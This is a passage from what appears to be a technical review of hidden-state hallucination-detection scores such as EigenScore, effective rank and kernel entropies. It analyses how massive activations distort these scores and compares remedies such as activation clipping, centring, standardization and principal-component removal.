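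Results from Wang and colleagues allow a rough comparison between models. They include discrete semantic entropy, which uses a separate model to group the ten answers by meaning and then computes the entropy of the group sizes. Massive activations can't distort this score because it doesn't use the tested model's hidden states. Averaged over four question-answering datasets, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.4 points higher than discrete semantic entropy's for both Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat, and 0.4 points lower for Mistral-7B. Mistral is the most exposed of the three, so massive endings would produce a gap in this direction, but a gap this small could easily be chance. If mixtures were frequent, the gap should have been larger.

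### Effective rank

Wang and colleagues propose a score that discards the overall scale of the embeddings. They take the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the uncentred embedding matrix, divide them by their sum to get proportions $p_i$, and compute

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

This score is 1 if all embeddings point in the same direction and 10 if ten embeddings are perpendicular and equally long. They interpret it as the effective number of distinct meanings among the answers. Unlike matrix entropy, it uses singular values instead of their squares, which gives weaker directions more weight. It has no ridge term, so repeated answers contribute exactly zero.

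Under ordinary conditions, effective rank performs almost the same as EigenScore. With ten answers and the middle layer, its AUROC was higher in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but never by more than 0.9 points. The average AUROC for Llama-2-7B-chat was 0.764 with effective rank, 0.762 with EigenScore and 0.759 with discrete semantic entropy. All three scores increase when the model's answers vary more, which probably explains most of the similarity.

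Large coordinates affect the two spectral scores in opposite ways. For the iron question, subtracting the ridge term from the published eigenvalues and applying the formula gives an effective rank of 5.0. If the shared direction became three times as strong, EigenScore would rise by 0.10 and the effective rank would fall to 3.0. The next table shows the effect of one massive ending. For the iron question, a massive direction replaces the weakest of the seven.

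| Answers | EigenScore | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ten identical answers | −2.63 | 1.0 |
| The same, with one massive ending | −2.00 | 1.2 |
| Iron question | −1.40 | 5.0 |
| The same, with one massive ending | −0.90 | 1.5 |

EigenScore becomes more likely to flag consistent answers, and effective rank becomes more likely to miss inconsistent ones. The model answered the "a substitute" question correctly with two trivially different wordings, and that question also has an effective rank of 1.5. With a single massive ending, effective rank could therefore fail to distinguish seven conflicting answers from consistent ones.

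Comparing layers gives a weak check on whether this happens in practice. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the average AUROC was 0.764 at the middle layer and 0.763 at the last, where massive activations have largely disappeared. If answers ending in a massive token had often affected the middle-layer scores, the last layer should have done noticeably better. This model seldom has massive tokens in its answers, so the check would be more informative for Mixtral or LLaMA2-70B.

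### Volumes from a separate encoder

*Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a log-determinant like EigenScore's, but takes the embeddings from a separate sentence encoder, so the method can be used with closed models. It scales each embedding to length 1, uses principal component analysis to keep only the directions of greatest variance, and adds a ridge term of $10^{-10}$.

Scaling each embedding to length 1 prevents one answer from producing an enormous eigenvalue, but it doesn't remove a direction that all the embeddings share. If the encoder gave every embedding one very large coordinate, the scaling would also shrink the informative differences, because that coordinate would take up most of the length. Whether this happens depends only on the encoder, since the tested model's hidden states aren't used.

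The tiny ridge term makes the score much more sensitive to repeated answers. A log-determinant gives the smallest eigenvalues the same weight as the largest, and for repeated answers the smallest consist of the ridge term alone. Raising this term from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-8}$ would add 4.6 to the score for each repeated answer, while doubling the largest eigenvalue would add 0.7. This contradicts Li and colleagues' argument that the ridge term doesn't affect the measurement because it is negligible next to the matrix's spectral norm (its largest eigenvalue).

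The low floor also magnifies trivial differences. Compared with an exact repetition, a variant with an eigenvalue of 0.001 raises the score 78% as much as one with an eigenvalue of 0.1. With a ridge term of 0.001, it would raise the score 15% as much. If the reduced embeddings have fewer dimensions than there are answers, some eigenvalues are at the floor for every question, and the count of wordings can't exceed the number of dimensions.

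Li and colleagues also apply the score to paraphrases of a question to test whether the question is ambiguous. On a balanced set of about 3,000 questions, using 20 paraphrases of each, the score classified 58.0% correctly, compared with 50.2% for semantic entropy. This is clearly better than semantic entropy, but not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

*Hallucination Detox* (2024) approximates EigenScore without building the covariance matrix. The method estimates the eigenvalue distribution and returns a value between −1 and 1. Because this requires altering the eigenvalues, the paper suggests treating the result as a separate metric. Such methods usually rescale a matrix so that its eigenvalues fit into a fixed interval. If the largest eigenvalue sets that scale, the shared direction would affect every other eigenvalue, and the score would lose the main protection that EigenScore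 gets from averaging logarithms.

### Kernel entropies

A kernel entropy replaces the inner product with another measure of similarity. With a Gaussian kernel, the similarity of two answers is

$$k_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\ell$ sets the distance at which answers count as different. Dividing this matrix by $K$ makes its eigenvalues add up to 1, and the score is their Shannon entropy.

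Components shared by all answers cancel in $z_i - z_j$, so anisotropy and constant outlier dimensions have no effect. If one answer ends in a token with massive activations, the effect is limited because its similarity to the other answers can't fall below zero. Nine identical answers and one very distant one give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33 nats, whether the distance comes from a different meaning or from a full stop with massive activations. Two distant groups of five identical answers give 0.69 nats, so the score depends on how evenly the answers divide.

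Setting $\ell$ to the average distance between answers can bring the problem back. One massive ending affects 9 of the 45 pairs, which raises the average to about 600 or more. Ordinary answers, whose embeddings are about 30 apart, would then have a similarity of 0.999 and look identical. The median distance would hardly change.

Chatterjee and colleagues apply kernels to hidden states to measure the statistical dependence between selected tokens of the prompt and of a single response. They report almost the same performance with different kernels. That is encouraging, but their vectors differ from those used in a kernel entropy over sampled answers, and they don't test how mixed endings would affect that entropy.

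## Clipping extreme activations

Clipping replaces every value beyond a lower or upper threshold with that threshold. Chen and colleagues include a clipping step in their main EigenScore results. The step acts on a later layer than the one that supplies the embeddings, so it affects the covariance matrix only by changing which answers the model gives. It raises the AUROC by about one point. Clipping the stored hidden states just before building the matrix would be a different operation, and there seems to be no published test of it.

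### The clipping rule

While the model generates its ten answers, the program intervenes at the penultimate layer, where Chen and colleagues found many extreme values in LLaMA-7B. It replaces each value $h$ by

$$\text{FC}(h) = \min\big(\max(h,\, h_{\min}),\, h_{\max}\big)$$

Each coordinate has its own two thresholds, computed from a memory bank of 3,000 token hidden states. New hidden states replace old ones in the bank as the model runs. For each coordinate, $h_{\max}$ marks off the largest 0.2% of the stored values and $h_{\min}$ the smallest 0.2%. Since 0.2% of 3,000 is six, clipping changes a new value only if it would rank among roughly the six largest or six smallest in the bank.

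Chen and colleagues base the 0.2% on the three-sigma rule, under which about 0.27% of a normal distribution lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. Their rule clips 0.4% in total, which for a normal distribution puts the cutoff at about 2.9 standard deviations. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, it clips about 16 coordinates per token on average. Clipping and computing EigenScore together take 0.06 seconds per question.

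The rule shrinks only rare values that are extreme for their own coordinate. An outlier dimension with values near 10 at every token gets thresholds near 10, so clipping barely changes it. Clipping also barely changes a direction that all hidden states share. The memory bank makes the result depend on the order of the questions, because the same question can get different thresholds after different earlier questions.

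### Origin in image classification

The idea comes from out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognizing inputs unlike a model's training data. Image classifiers often assign such inputs to a known class with high confidence. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, looked for the cause in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Familiar images produced similar average activations in all units of the layer, while unfamiliar ones produced very large activations in some units. ReAct caps each activation at a threshold $c$ before the last layer computes the class scores:

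$$\bar h = \min(h, c)$$

There is no lower threshold because these activations are never negative. Unfamiliar images have more activation above $c$, so the cap lowers their class scores more and makes them easier to separate from familiar ones.

The table shows how the threshold affected a detector based on class scores, with results averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images. Each percentile refers to the activations on familiar images.

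| Threshold percentile | AUROC | Accuracy on familiar images |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.862 | 75.1% |
| 99 | 0.905 | 75.1% |
| 90 | 0.930 | 73.8% |
| 80 | 0.895 | 71.9% |
| 65 | 0.741 | 67.1% |
| 10 | 0.576 | 1.2% |

Clipping at the 90th percentile gained almost seven points, but clipping at the 65th did much worse than no clipping. The gain also varied by dataset, with the same detector improving by only 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes.

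Chen and colleagues cite as inspiration ReAct, their own earlier work on pruning neurons, and a 2022 activation-shaping method by Djurisic and colleagues. Their method clips 0.4% of values, while ReAct clips 10%. ReAct sets its threshold from images known to be familiar, whereas they set theirs from the memory bank, which mixes tokens from right and wrong answers.

Sun and colleagues trace the large activations that ReAct clips to batch normalization, which rescales each unit with averages stored during training. When they recomputed those averages on the unfamiliar images, the large activations disappeared. LLaMA models don't have this cause because they use RMSNorm, which stores no averages. But batch normalization can't fully explain ReAct's success, because ReAct also helped networks with two other kinds of normalization, raising the AUROC from 0.854 to 0.875 with one and from 0.876 to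 0.938 with the other.

A LLaMA model normalizes the hidden state again before computing the next-token scores. Take a vector with one coordinate at 30 and 4,095 coordinates of magnitude 0.5. Clipping the large coordinate to 5 shortens the vector by 26%, and RMSNorm then makes the other coordinates about 35% larger than they would be without clipping. Clipping therefore shifts weight from the extreme coordinate to the rest, which could make the next-token probabilities either flatter or sharper. ReAct's argument that clipping lowers the output scores isn't enough to predict which.

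### How clipping reaches EigenScore

EigenScore compares embeddings from about layer 16 of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers, while clipping happens near the last layer. A token's hidden state at layer 16 depends only on the text so far and the layers below, so clipping can't change it within the same pass. Clipping also can't change later tokens' layer-16 states through attention, because each layer's attention uses the other tokens' states at the same depth. It affects only the layers above it and the probabilities of the next token. If the model sampled the same ten answers with and without clipping, EigenScore would be exactly the same.

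Clipping appears to affect how answers are generated, because the appendix by Chen and colleagues prints answers to the same questions with and without clipping, and the answers differ. Their description of clipping "during the computation of EigenScore" might suggest that clipped values enter the covariance matrix. LM-Polygraph's code computes the score from only the stored middle-layer embeddings of the last tokens, without clipping. That code is a third party's, so it confirms how the formula works but not what the original program does, for which the appendix is better evidence.

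Their ablation, which switches clipping on and off, supports the same conclusion. It covers EigenScore and two scores that use no covariance matrix. Length-normalized entropy is the average negative log-probability per token over the sampled answers, and lexical similarity uses only the text. OPT-6.7B is an older open model from Meta. Each table cell gives the AUROC without and then with clipping.

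| Score | LLaMA-7B, CoQA | LLaMA-7B, Natural Questions | OPT-6.7B, CoQA | OPT-6.7B, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.687, 0.700 | 0.728, 0.734 | 0.614, 0.626 | 0.740, 0.748 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.748, 0.766 | 0.738, 0.748 | 0.712, 0.726 | 0.715, 0.724 |
| EigenScore | 0.793, 0.804 | 0.759, 0.765 | 0.753, 0.765 | 0.771, 0.779 |

Lexical similarity has the largest single gain from clipping, 1.8 points, and the largest average gain, 1.3 points. Since it ignores hidden states, its whole gain must come from changes in the generated answers. EigenScore gains 0.9 points on average, slightly less than length-normalized entropy. If clipping also removed a distortion from the covariance matrix, we would expect EigenScore to gain more than the other two scores.

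### How solid the gain is

In their main results, Chen and colleagues apply clipping to EigenScore but not to the other scores, which exaggerates EigenScore's lead. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B, EigenScore beats lexical similarity by 5.6 points in the main results, but by 4.5 when neither score uses clipping and 3.8 when both do. On Natural Questions, the corresponding leads are 2.7, 2.1 and 1.7 points. EigenScore still leads in all four combinations of model and dataset.

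The gains are also close to the sampling error. An AUROC around 0.76 has a standard error of roughly one point on Natural Questions' 3,610 questions and about half a point on CoQA's 7,983. Using the same questions in both conditions makes the comparison more precise than these errors imply, but Chen and colleagues don't report repeated runs. All twelve differences in the table are positive, which is somewhat reassuring, but the three scores probably share the same sampled answers, which would leave only four separate comparisons.

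How the thresholds are set matters more than whether activations are clipped at all. Chen and colleagues tried two alternatives to the memory bank, setting thresholds from the current input alone or computing them in advance from a batch of inputs. Their comparison omits the result without clipping, so the table adds it from the LLaMA-7B ablation.

| Source of thresholds | CoQA | Natural Questions |
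|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.793 | 0.759 |
| Current input | 0.781 | 0.748 |
| Batch computed in advance | 0.799 | 0.753 |
| Memory bank | 0.804 | 0.765 |

Clipping does worse than no clipping in three of six results, on both datasets with thresholds from the current input and on Natural Questions with precomputed thresholds. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to activation distributions that vary between samples and datasets. A short input also contains too few tokens to locate the outermost 0.2% of values. With 100 tokens, the estimated thresholds would lie near the largest and smallest values observed. A new value would have about a 2% chance of falling outside that range, so clipping would affect about 80 coordinates per token instead of 16. The memory bank is the best of three variants on the same datasets used for the main results, so part of its advantage may be luck.

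The two models date from 2022 and 2023, and later software doesn't replicate the test on newer ones. LM-Polygraph's EigenScore and the version that *OpenHalDet* describes both omit clipping. *OpenHalDet*'s version uses cached answers and their hidden states, so testing clipping there would require generating a separate set of answers with clipping on. Its default embeddings also come from the last layer, which is above the clipped one. Clipping would therefore change both the answers and the embeddings, which would make a gain harder to interpret.

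### Repeated answers in the appendix

Clipping is meant to catch errors that the model repeats with confidence. Chen and colleagues argue that extreme features make such repetition more likely, and give four examples from Natural Questions.

| Question | Average number of extreme features | Answers | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer on "The Great Gig in the Sky" | 15 | All "freddie mercury" | −2.63 |
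| Top five wine-producing states | 13 | Almost always "California" | −2.42 |
| Place of the first Persian Gulf War | 3 | Six wordings, mostly Iraq or Kuwait | −1.62 |
| Number of seasons of *Rules of Engagement* | 2 | Seven wordings | −1.60 |

The pattern fits, but the evaluation counts all four of the model's answers as wrong. Without examples of repeated correct answers, we can't tell whether extreme features accompany unjustified confidence or confidence in general. The counts of 15 and 13 also may not be high. If they use the clipping thresholds, an average token should have about 16 extreme features, and the two questions with varied answers would be the unusual ones.

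Three further examples show the effect of clipping, but they support the method less than Chen and colleagues suggest. One asks who the player is in *Assassin's Creed 4*. Without clipping, the model answered "Edward Kenway" all ten times. The dataset's reference answer is "third-person perspective", so the evaluation treats this as a hallucination, but Kenway is the game's main character. With clipping, only four answers named him. The others named Connor and Ezio, from earlier games in the series, and Alexander Hamilton. EigenScore rose from −2.67 to −1.68, just above the threshold of −1.74, so the example counts as a success even though clipping had made the model unsure of a correct answer.

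The wine question has a similar problem. Its reference answer is "Washington", although the question asks for five states and California produces the most wine. With clipping, the answers also included New York, Washington and Michigan, and the score rose to −1.32. Several different answers to a question with several right answers aren't a sign of error. (Nine eigenvalues exceed the ridge term here, although the printed answers have only five wordings, so the printed versions have probably lost some text.)

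Freddie Mercury is the only clearly wrong answer of the three, since the singer was Clare Torry. Clipping changed one of the ten answers to "claire torry" and raised the score to −2.38, which is still far below the threshold. The detector missed the error with and without clipping.

Three chosen examples can't show how often clipping disturbs right answers compared with wrong ones. The AUROC gains suggest that it disturbs wrong answers somewhat more, at least as the automatic labels define them. Raising the sampling temperature also makes answers more varied, and Chen and colleagues found that their scores depend strongly on temperature. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and didn't compare clipping with a temperature increase that produces equally varied answers. That comparison would show whether the extreme values matter or whether any extra randomness would have the same effect.

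The ablation doesn't report how clipping affects answer accuracy either. A user could avoid any loss by taking the final answer from the unmodified model and using clipping only for the ten samples. Sun and colleagues suggest the same approach for images, where the classifier can go back to the original activations once the detector accepts an input.

### Massive activations and clipping inside the model

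Clipping near the end of the network avoids most massive activations, at least in LLaMA2-7B and probably in the original LLaMA-7B. Clipping at a middle layer instead, so that it also affects the embeddings, would be risky. Setting massive activations to zero at an early layer ruined LLaMA2-7B's predictions, and reducing a value of 2,500 to an ordinary threshold is close to setting it to zero.

If the memory bank stores prompt tokens too, its clipping rule would cause this damage only when the texts are long. Suppose each text has one massive token. With texts of 100 tokens, the bank contains about 30 massive tokens, which have the 30 largest values in the affected coordinate. The threshold is the sixth largest value, so it is itself massive and clipping changes almost nothing. With texts of 1,000 tokens, the bank contains only about three massive tokens, so the threshold is an ordinary value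 and clipping removes the massive activation. The change occurs at about 500 tokens, where massive tokens make up 0.2% of the bank. If the bank stores only generated tokens but the program also clips the prompt, the threshold will usually be an ordinary value whatever the length of the texts.

Clipping at the penultimate layer isn't safe in every model. In Qwen3 8B, the last layer's feed-forward block does part of the cancelling, so some of the massive value is present just before it. In hybrid models, the large values peak before each full-attention layer, so the penultimate layer is at a peak if the last layer uses full attention. Clipping there would change the first token's contribution to the last layer's attention. This should do less damage than clipping at layer 2, because only one layer remains, but the published results for LLaMA-7B and OPT-6.7B don't show how much damage it would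 do.

### Clipping a stored copy

The alternative is to let the model run normally, save its hidden states, and clip the saved copy before computing the matrix.

| | Clipping during generation, near the last layer | Clipping a stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | Can change | Stay the same |
| Middle-layer embeddings | Change only if the answers change | Change directly |
| Massive values in the matrix | Remain | Shrink to the threshold |
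| Ten identical wrong answers | Can become different | Stay identical |
| Risk to the model's predictions | Some | None |

Clipping a copy of the activations can't catch an error that the model repeats word for word in every answer, because identical vectors stay identical after clipping and EigenScore still measures no spread. This holds only if the thresholds stay fixed for all ten answers. If a memory bank updated them between answers, identical answers could get slightly different embeddings. In LM-Polygraph's version of EigenScore, a difference of 0.1 in one coordinate of one answer's embedding would add 0.23 to the score, about a sixth of what a new wording typically adds.

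The clipped copy can fix the distortion from massive activations. In the example of a 100-token text whose first token has a norm of 2,970, suppose clipping reduces the two massive values to 10 and −10, leaving the token with a norm of about 33. Matrix entropy then rises from 0.10 to 4.60, close to its maximum of 4.61. The first token's extra contribution to Hidden Score would differ by 0.01 between texts of 10 and 20 tokens, compared with 0.46 before clipping. D-Score's cutoff would no longer depend on the first token's norm.

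Clipping would help EigenScore when one of the ten answers ends on a massive token. If clipping reduces the massive values to a combined size of 10, they raise the score only as much as an outlier dimension of that size would. An answer ending on a full stop would still count as a new wording, because the full stop's ordinary coordinates differ from those of a word.

These benefits require suitable thresholds, which the 0.2% rule would often fail to provide. If the reference texts are short, the threshold for a massive coordinate is also massive, as in the memory bank, so the copy would keep the values that clipping was supposed to remove. Leaving the first token and other massive tokens out of the reference set would solve this. A single threshold for all coordinates would also work, but it would clip outlier dimensions too and remove any information in how they vary.

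There is little evidence on whether clipping a copy of the activations improves detection. ReAct's gains all come from scores based on the network's output, after the clipped values have passed through the last layer. Sun and colleagues call the Mahalanobis score, which measures distances between feature vectors using a covariance matrix, "less compatible with ReAct" because it uses the features instead of the output, but they don't report results for the combination.

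A useful test would clip the embeddings of a fixed set of answers from a model with massive activations at delimiters, such as Mixtral, where mixed endings are most likely. LM-Polygraph passes the saved embeddings to EigenScore as an array, so clipping would take one extra line of code and no new sampling.

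## Centring, rescaling and removing dimensions

Unlike clipping, the other remedies transform every vector or leave out some vectors or coordinates. Researchers developed most of them to compare words and sentences, and most of the evidence comes from that field. Their value for a hallucination score depends on what they remove from the matrix.

| Operation | Removes | Leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
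| Dropping massive tokens | The longest vectors | The direction that ordinary tokens share |
| Subtracting a mean | The shared vector | High variance in outlier dimensions |
| Scaling to unit length | Differences in length | The shared direction |
| Applying the model's own normalization | Differences in length | The shared direction, reweighted by coordinate |
| Standardizing each dimension | The mean and unequal variances | Correlations between coordinates |
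| Deleting chosen dimensions | Everything in those coordinates | Everything in the others |
| Removing top principal components | The mean and the directions of greatest variance | The remaining directions |

### Two answers with a shared direction

Suppose two answers have the embeddings $10u + e_1$ and $10u + e_2$, where $u$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The embeddings share only the component $10u$. Each has a squared length of 101 and their inner product is 100, so their cosine similarity is about 0.99.

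| Treatment | Eigenvalues | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 201 and 1 | 201 |
| Unit length | 1.99 and 0.0099 | 0.02 |
| Shared part subtracted | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| The two answers' own mean subtracted | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Own mean subtracted, then unit length | 2 and 0 | 0 |

With unit-length vectors, the entries of the Gram matrix are cosine similarities. Its determinant is 0.02, which suggests that the two answers are nearly identical. Subtracting the shared part $10u$ lowers the cosine similarity to 0 and raises the determinant to 1, the maximum for two unit vectors.

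Subtracting the two answers' own average removes too much information. It leaves $\tfrac12(e_1 - e_2)$ and its negative, so the determinant is 0. Scaling these vectors to unit length then gives the eigenvalues 2 and 0 for any two different answers, whether they are near-synonyms or contradictions.

A program can avoid this by taking the mean from a separate reference set, or by using the answers' own mean and leaving the resulting zero eigenvalue out of the product. For $K$ linearly independent vectors, the two determinants have an exact relationship:

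$$\log\det G = \log\operatorname{pdet} G_c + \log K + 2\log\delta$$

Here $G_c$ is the Gram matrix after subtracting the vectors' own mean, and pdet is the product of its nonzero eigenvalues. $\delta$ is the distance from the origin to the flat surface (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent) through all the vectors. In the example, $\delta^2$ is 100.5, and $1 \times 2 \times 100.5 = 201$. Centring on the answers' own mean therefore removes one additive term and keeps everything that depends on the distances between answers.

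EigenScore's ridge term also handles the rank lost to centring. With ten answers, centring leaves one more eigenvalue at 0.001, which lowers every question's score by 0.3 in base-10 units and so doesn't affect the ranking. Questions with ten identical answers would all score −3, rather than being ranked arbitrarily by the lengths of their embeddings.

### When rescaling cannot change the ranking

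Some scores would not need any of these remedies. Suppose a score is the log-determinant of a $d \times d$ covariance matrix $C$ with full rank. If a program multiplies every vector by the same invertible matrix $A$, the covariance becomes $ACA^\top$, and

$$\log\det(ACA^\top) = \log\det C + 2\log|\det A|$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the AUROC. $A$ could standardize the coordinates with fixed reference statistics, or decorrelate them fully. Subtracting a fixed vector doesn't change the covariance. Scaling to unit length can change the AUROC, because each vector gets its own factor.

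EigenScore and Hidden Score don't meet these conditions. A full-rank covariance matrix in LLaMA2-7B requires at least 4,097 vectors, but EigenScore has only ten, and most texts have far fewer than 4,097 tokens. The smaller Gram matrix has a nonzero determinant, but $A$ changes that determinant by an amount that depends on which directions the vectors span. Suppose $A$ divides the first coordinate by 10. The determinant drops from 1 to 0.01 for a question whose answers are unit vectors along coordinates 1 and 2, but stays at 1 if the answers are unit vectors along coordinates 2 and 3.

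With a ridge term, the effect of $A$ has a simple interpretation. For a matrix $Z$ with $K$ columns,

$$\det(Z^\top A^\top A Z + \alpha I_K) = \alpha^{K-d}\,(\det A)^2\,\det\big(ZZ^\top + \alpha (A^\top A)^{-1}\big)$$

Only the last factor depends on the answers. Rescaling the vectors is therefore equivalent to keeping the original vectors and using a different ridge term in each direction. If $A$ divides each coordinate $i$ by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the ridge term for that coordinate becomes $\alpha\sigma_i^2$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the ridge term is 0.1 for an outlier dimension with a standard deviation of 10 and 0.00025 for an ordinary coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.5. A difference between answers is then measured relative to how much the coordinate usually varies.

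The result doesn't extend to matrix entropy, even with full rank. Suppose one text has variances of 100 and 1 in two uncorrelated coordinates, and another has 10 and 10. Their determinants are equal, but their entropies are 0.06 and 0.69. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 changes the variances to 1 and 1 for the first text and 0.1 and 10 for the second. The determinants are still equal, but the entropies are now 0.69 and 0.06.

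### Dropping massive tokens

For scores over the tokens of one text, the simplest remedy is to leave massive tokens out of the matrix, which doesn't change the other hidden states. If only the first token is massive, a program can drop it by position. If delimiters are massive too, it could drop every token whose vector is, for example, at least ten times the median length.

This probably loses little information, because a model's own normalization largely erases the differences between massive tokens, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out.

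EigenScore uses only one vector per answer, so dropping that vector would lose the answer. A program could instead use the vector from the last token without massive activations.

Dropping tokens with massive activations does not remove the direction that ordinary tokens share. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between tokens in first position. Among all other tokens, the average was still 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa.

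### Unit length and the model's own normalization

Scaling every token's vector to length 1 prevents a single token from producing a dominant eigenvalue. In the idealized text of 100 tokens with perpendicular vectors, this scaling raises matrix entropy from 0.10 to the maximum of 4.61.

However, scaling can lower Hidden Score considerably when a text has two nearly parallel massive tokens, the second of which can be a full stop. In the earlier example, the two differ by a perpendicular part of norm 30, so before scaling the second adds about as much volume as an ordinary token and has almost no effect on the score. Scaling shrinks that part to 0.01, which lowers the mean log eigenvalue by 0.09 in a text of 100 tokens and by 0.46 in a text of 20.

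Scaling also makes a shared direction more harmful. In the two-answer example, it reduces the eigenvalue for the disagreement from 1 to 0.0099. If the shared vector had a length of 100 instead of 10, that eigenvalue would be 0.0001, a tenth of EigenScore's ridge term, and the disagreement would barely affect the score.

The model's own normalization layer has a similar effect. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) writes RMSNorm as

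$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2/d + \epsilon}}$$

where $\gamma$ contains the learned scaling factors and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Apart from $\gamma$, this scales every vector to a length of about $\sqrt{d}$. An ordinary coordinate with the value 0.5 becomes about 1 in a token of norm 30, but only 0.01 in a token of norm 2,970.

The factors in $\gamma$ were trained for prediction and can enlarge outlier dimensions as well as shrink them. *BERT Busters* (2021) attributes the outlier dimensions of BERT-type models to large scaling factors and biases that recur in the same coordinate throughout the network. Applying the normalization layer therefore does not reliably remove these dimensions.

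### Subtracting a reference mean

Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, tested two ways of removing a shared direction from the output of sentence-embedding models. They estimated the mean $\mu$ from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, then either subtracted it from each embedding $e$ or projected the embedding off the direction $\hat\mu = \mu/\lVert\mu\rVert$:

$$e - \mu \qquad\text{or}\qquad e - (e\cdot\hat\mu)\,\hat\mu$$

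Both versions then scaled the result to length 1.

Projection is less sensitive than subtraction to an error in the estimated length of the mean. If the estimate in the two-answer example were $9u$ instead of $10u$, subtraction would leave the answers with a cosine similarity of 0.5, while projection would still give 0. But projection deletes any real difference between the answers along $\hat\mu$, whereas subtraction preserves it. Neither method corrects an error in the estimated direction of the mean.

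By Ren and colleagues' criterion, projection improved classification in 29 of 38 models and worsened it in none. They added models with large means after early results suggested that these benefit most, so the count overstates how often projection would help a typical model. The gains were also small. In a closer comparison of five models, projection changed the average score by between −0.05 and +0.69 percentage points, while removing a random direction changed it by at most 0.03.

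A reference mean for a hallucination score should come from the same model and layer as the hidden states, and from the same kind of token. If the mean is taken over all tokens of ordinary text, it can include tokens with massive values. In LLaMA2-7B, if one token in every 100 has the average massive values of 2,557 and −1,507, the mean contains about 26 and −15 in those coordinates. Subtracting it would add a new shared vector of length about 30 to every ordinary token, about as long as the token's own hidden state in the idealized example. Leaving tokens with massive values out of the reference set avoids this.

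The ten answers to one question also share features specific to that question, such as its topic. Subtracting the answers' own mean removes these features, but subtracting a reference mean doesn't.

### Standardizing each dimension

Standardization, or z-scoring, subtracts each coordinate's mean over a reference set and divides by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Standardizing each coordinate puts outlier dimensions on the same scale as the rest, but its effect on massive activations depends on the reference set. If one reference token in 100 has the value 2,557 in some coordinate and the rest are near zero, the standard deviation is about 254, and the massive value becomes about 10 after standardization. An ordinary standardized vector with 4,096 coordinates has a length of about 64, so two values of this size make the first token only 2% longer. If the reference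 set excludes tokens with massive activations, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and the first token remains about ninety times longer than the others. These tokens should therefore be in both the reference set and the matrix, or in neither.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardization on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. For every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, they averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences and correlated the cosine similarity of each pair with its human rating. Standardization was the most successful of four methods and improved the correlation in all but BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most layers, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates have exceptionally high variance that subtraction doesn't reduce.

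The later layers seemed to represent word meaning poorly until the vectors were standardized. They then matched human ratings of word similarity as well as the middle layers did, or better. A comparison of layers for hallucination detection could be misleading for the same reason. But word similarity is different from truth, so the result doesn't show that standardization would improve EigenScore or Hidden Score.

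### Deleting dimensions and principal components

Deleting a coordinate from a stored copy of a hidden state is more drastic than rescaling it, but loses very little when the coordinate holds massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, removing coordinates 1415 and 2533 eliminates nearly all of the excess length and leaves 4,094 coordinates.

Removing outlier dimensions also reduces anisotropy. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most to average cosine similarity, anisotropy fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of the four models they tested.

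Large variance can also lie along a direction that combines many coordinates. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, use principal component analysis to find the top directions, $u_1, u_2, \dots$, and remove them. In its usual form, the method subtracts the mean and then the vector's components along the top $D$ directions:

$$x' = (x-\mu) - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \big(u_i\cdot(x-\mu)\big)\,u_i$$

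They recommend a $D$ of about $d/100$, which would be 41 for LLaMA2-7B. They developed the method for older word vectors, whose mean was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical vector. It raised the correlation with human similarity ratings by an average of 1.0 points for Word2Vec and 2.4 for GloVe across seven datasets, although GloVe lost 2.6 points on one of them.

The result depends on $D$, the number of components removed. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven from their transformers and found improvements in most layers, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Removing only one worked better for RoBERTa, but no value of $D$ helped much in GPT-2's final layer.

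The exact direction removed may matter less than expected. Ren and colleagues compared removing the mean direction with removing the top principal component in five embedding models. The two directions were almost perpendicular in three of the models, yet the average scores never differed by more than 0.18 points.

The components to remove, like the mean, must come from a reference set. In the two-answer example, the only direction left after subtracting the answers' own mean is $e_1 - e_2$, which is their entire disagreement. Removing the answers' own top component would delete that direction and leave two zero vectors. With ten answers, removing it would delete the largest disagreement among them.

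### Changing the similarity measure instead

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, kept the embeddings fixed and varied the similarity measure. The study embedded sentence pairs from seven datasets with 19 models, scored them with 19 similarity measures, and correlated the scores with human labels. It classed a model as crowded if a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. Nine models were crowded, most of them plain language models such as GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

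On the crowded models, cosine similarity had an average correlation of 0.324 with the labels. A measure that replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector scored 0.053 higher. On the other ten models, where cosine similarity averaged 0.602, no alternative was usefully better. Scaling every vector to length 1 hardly changed the gains, so the problem was how variance was distributed over directions rather than vector length.

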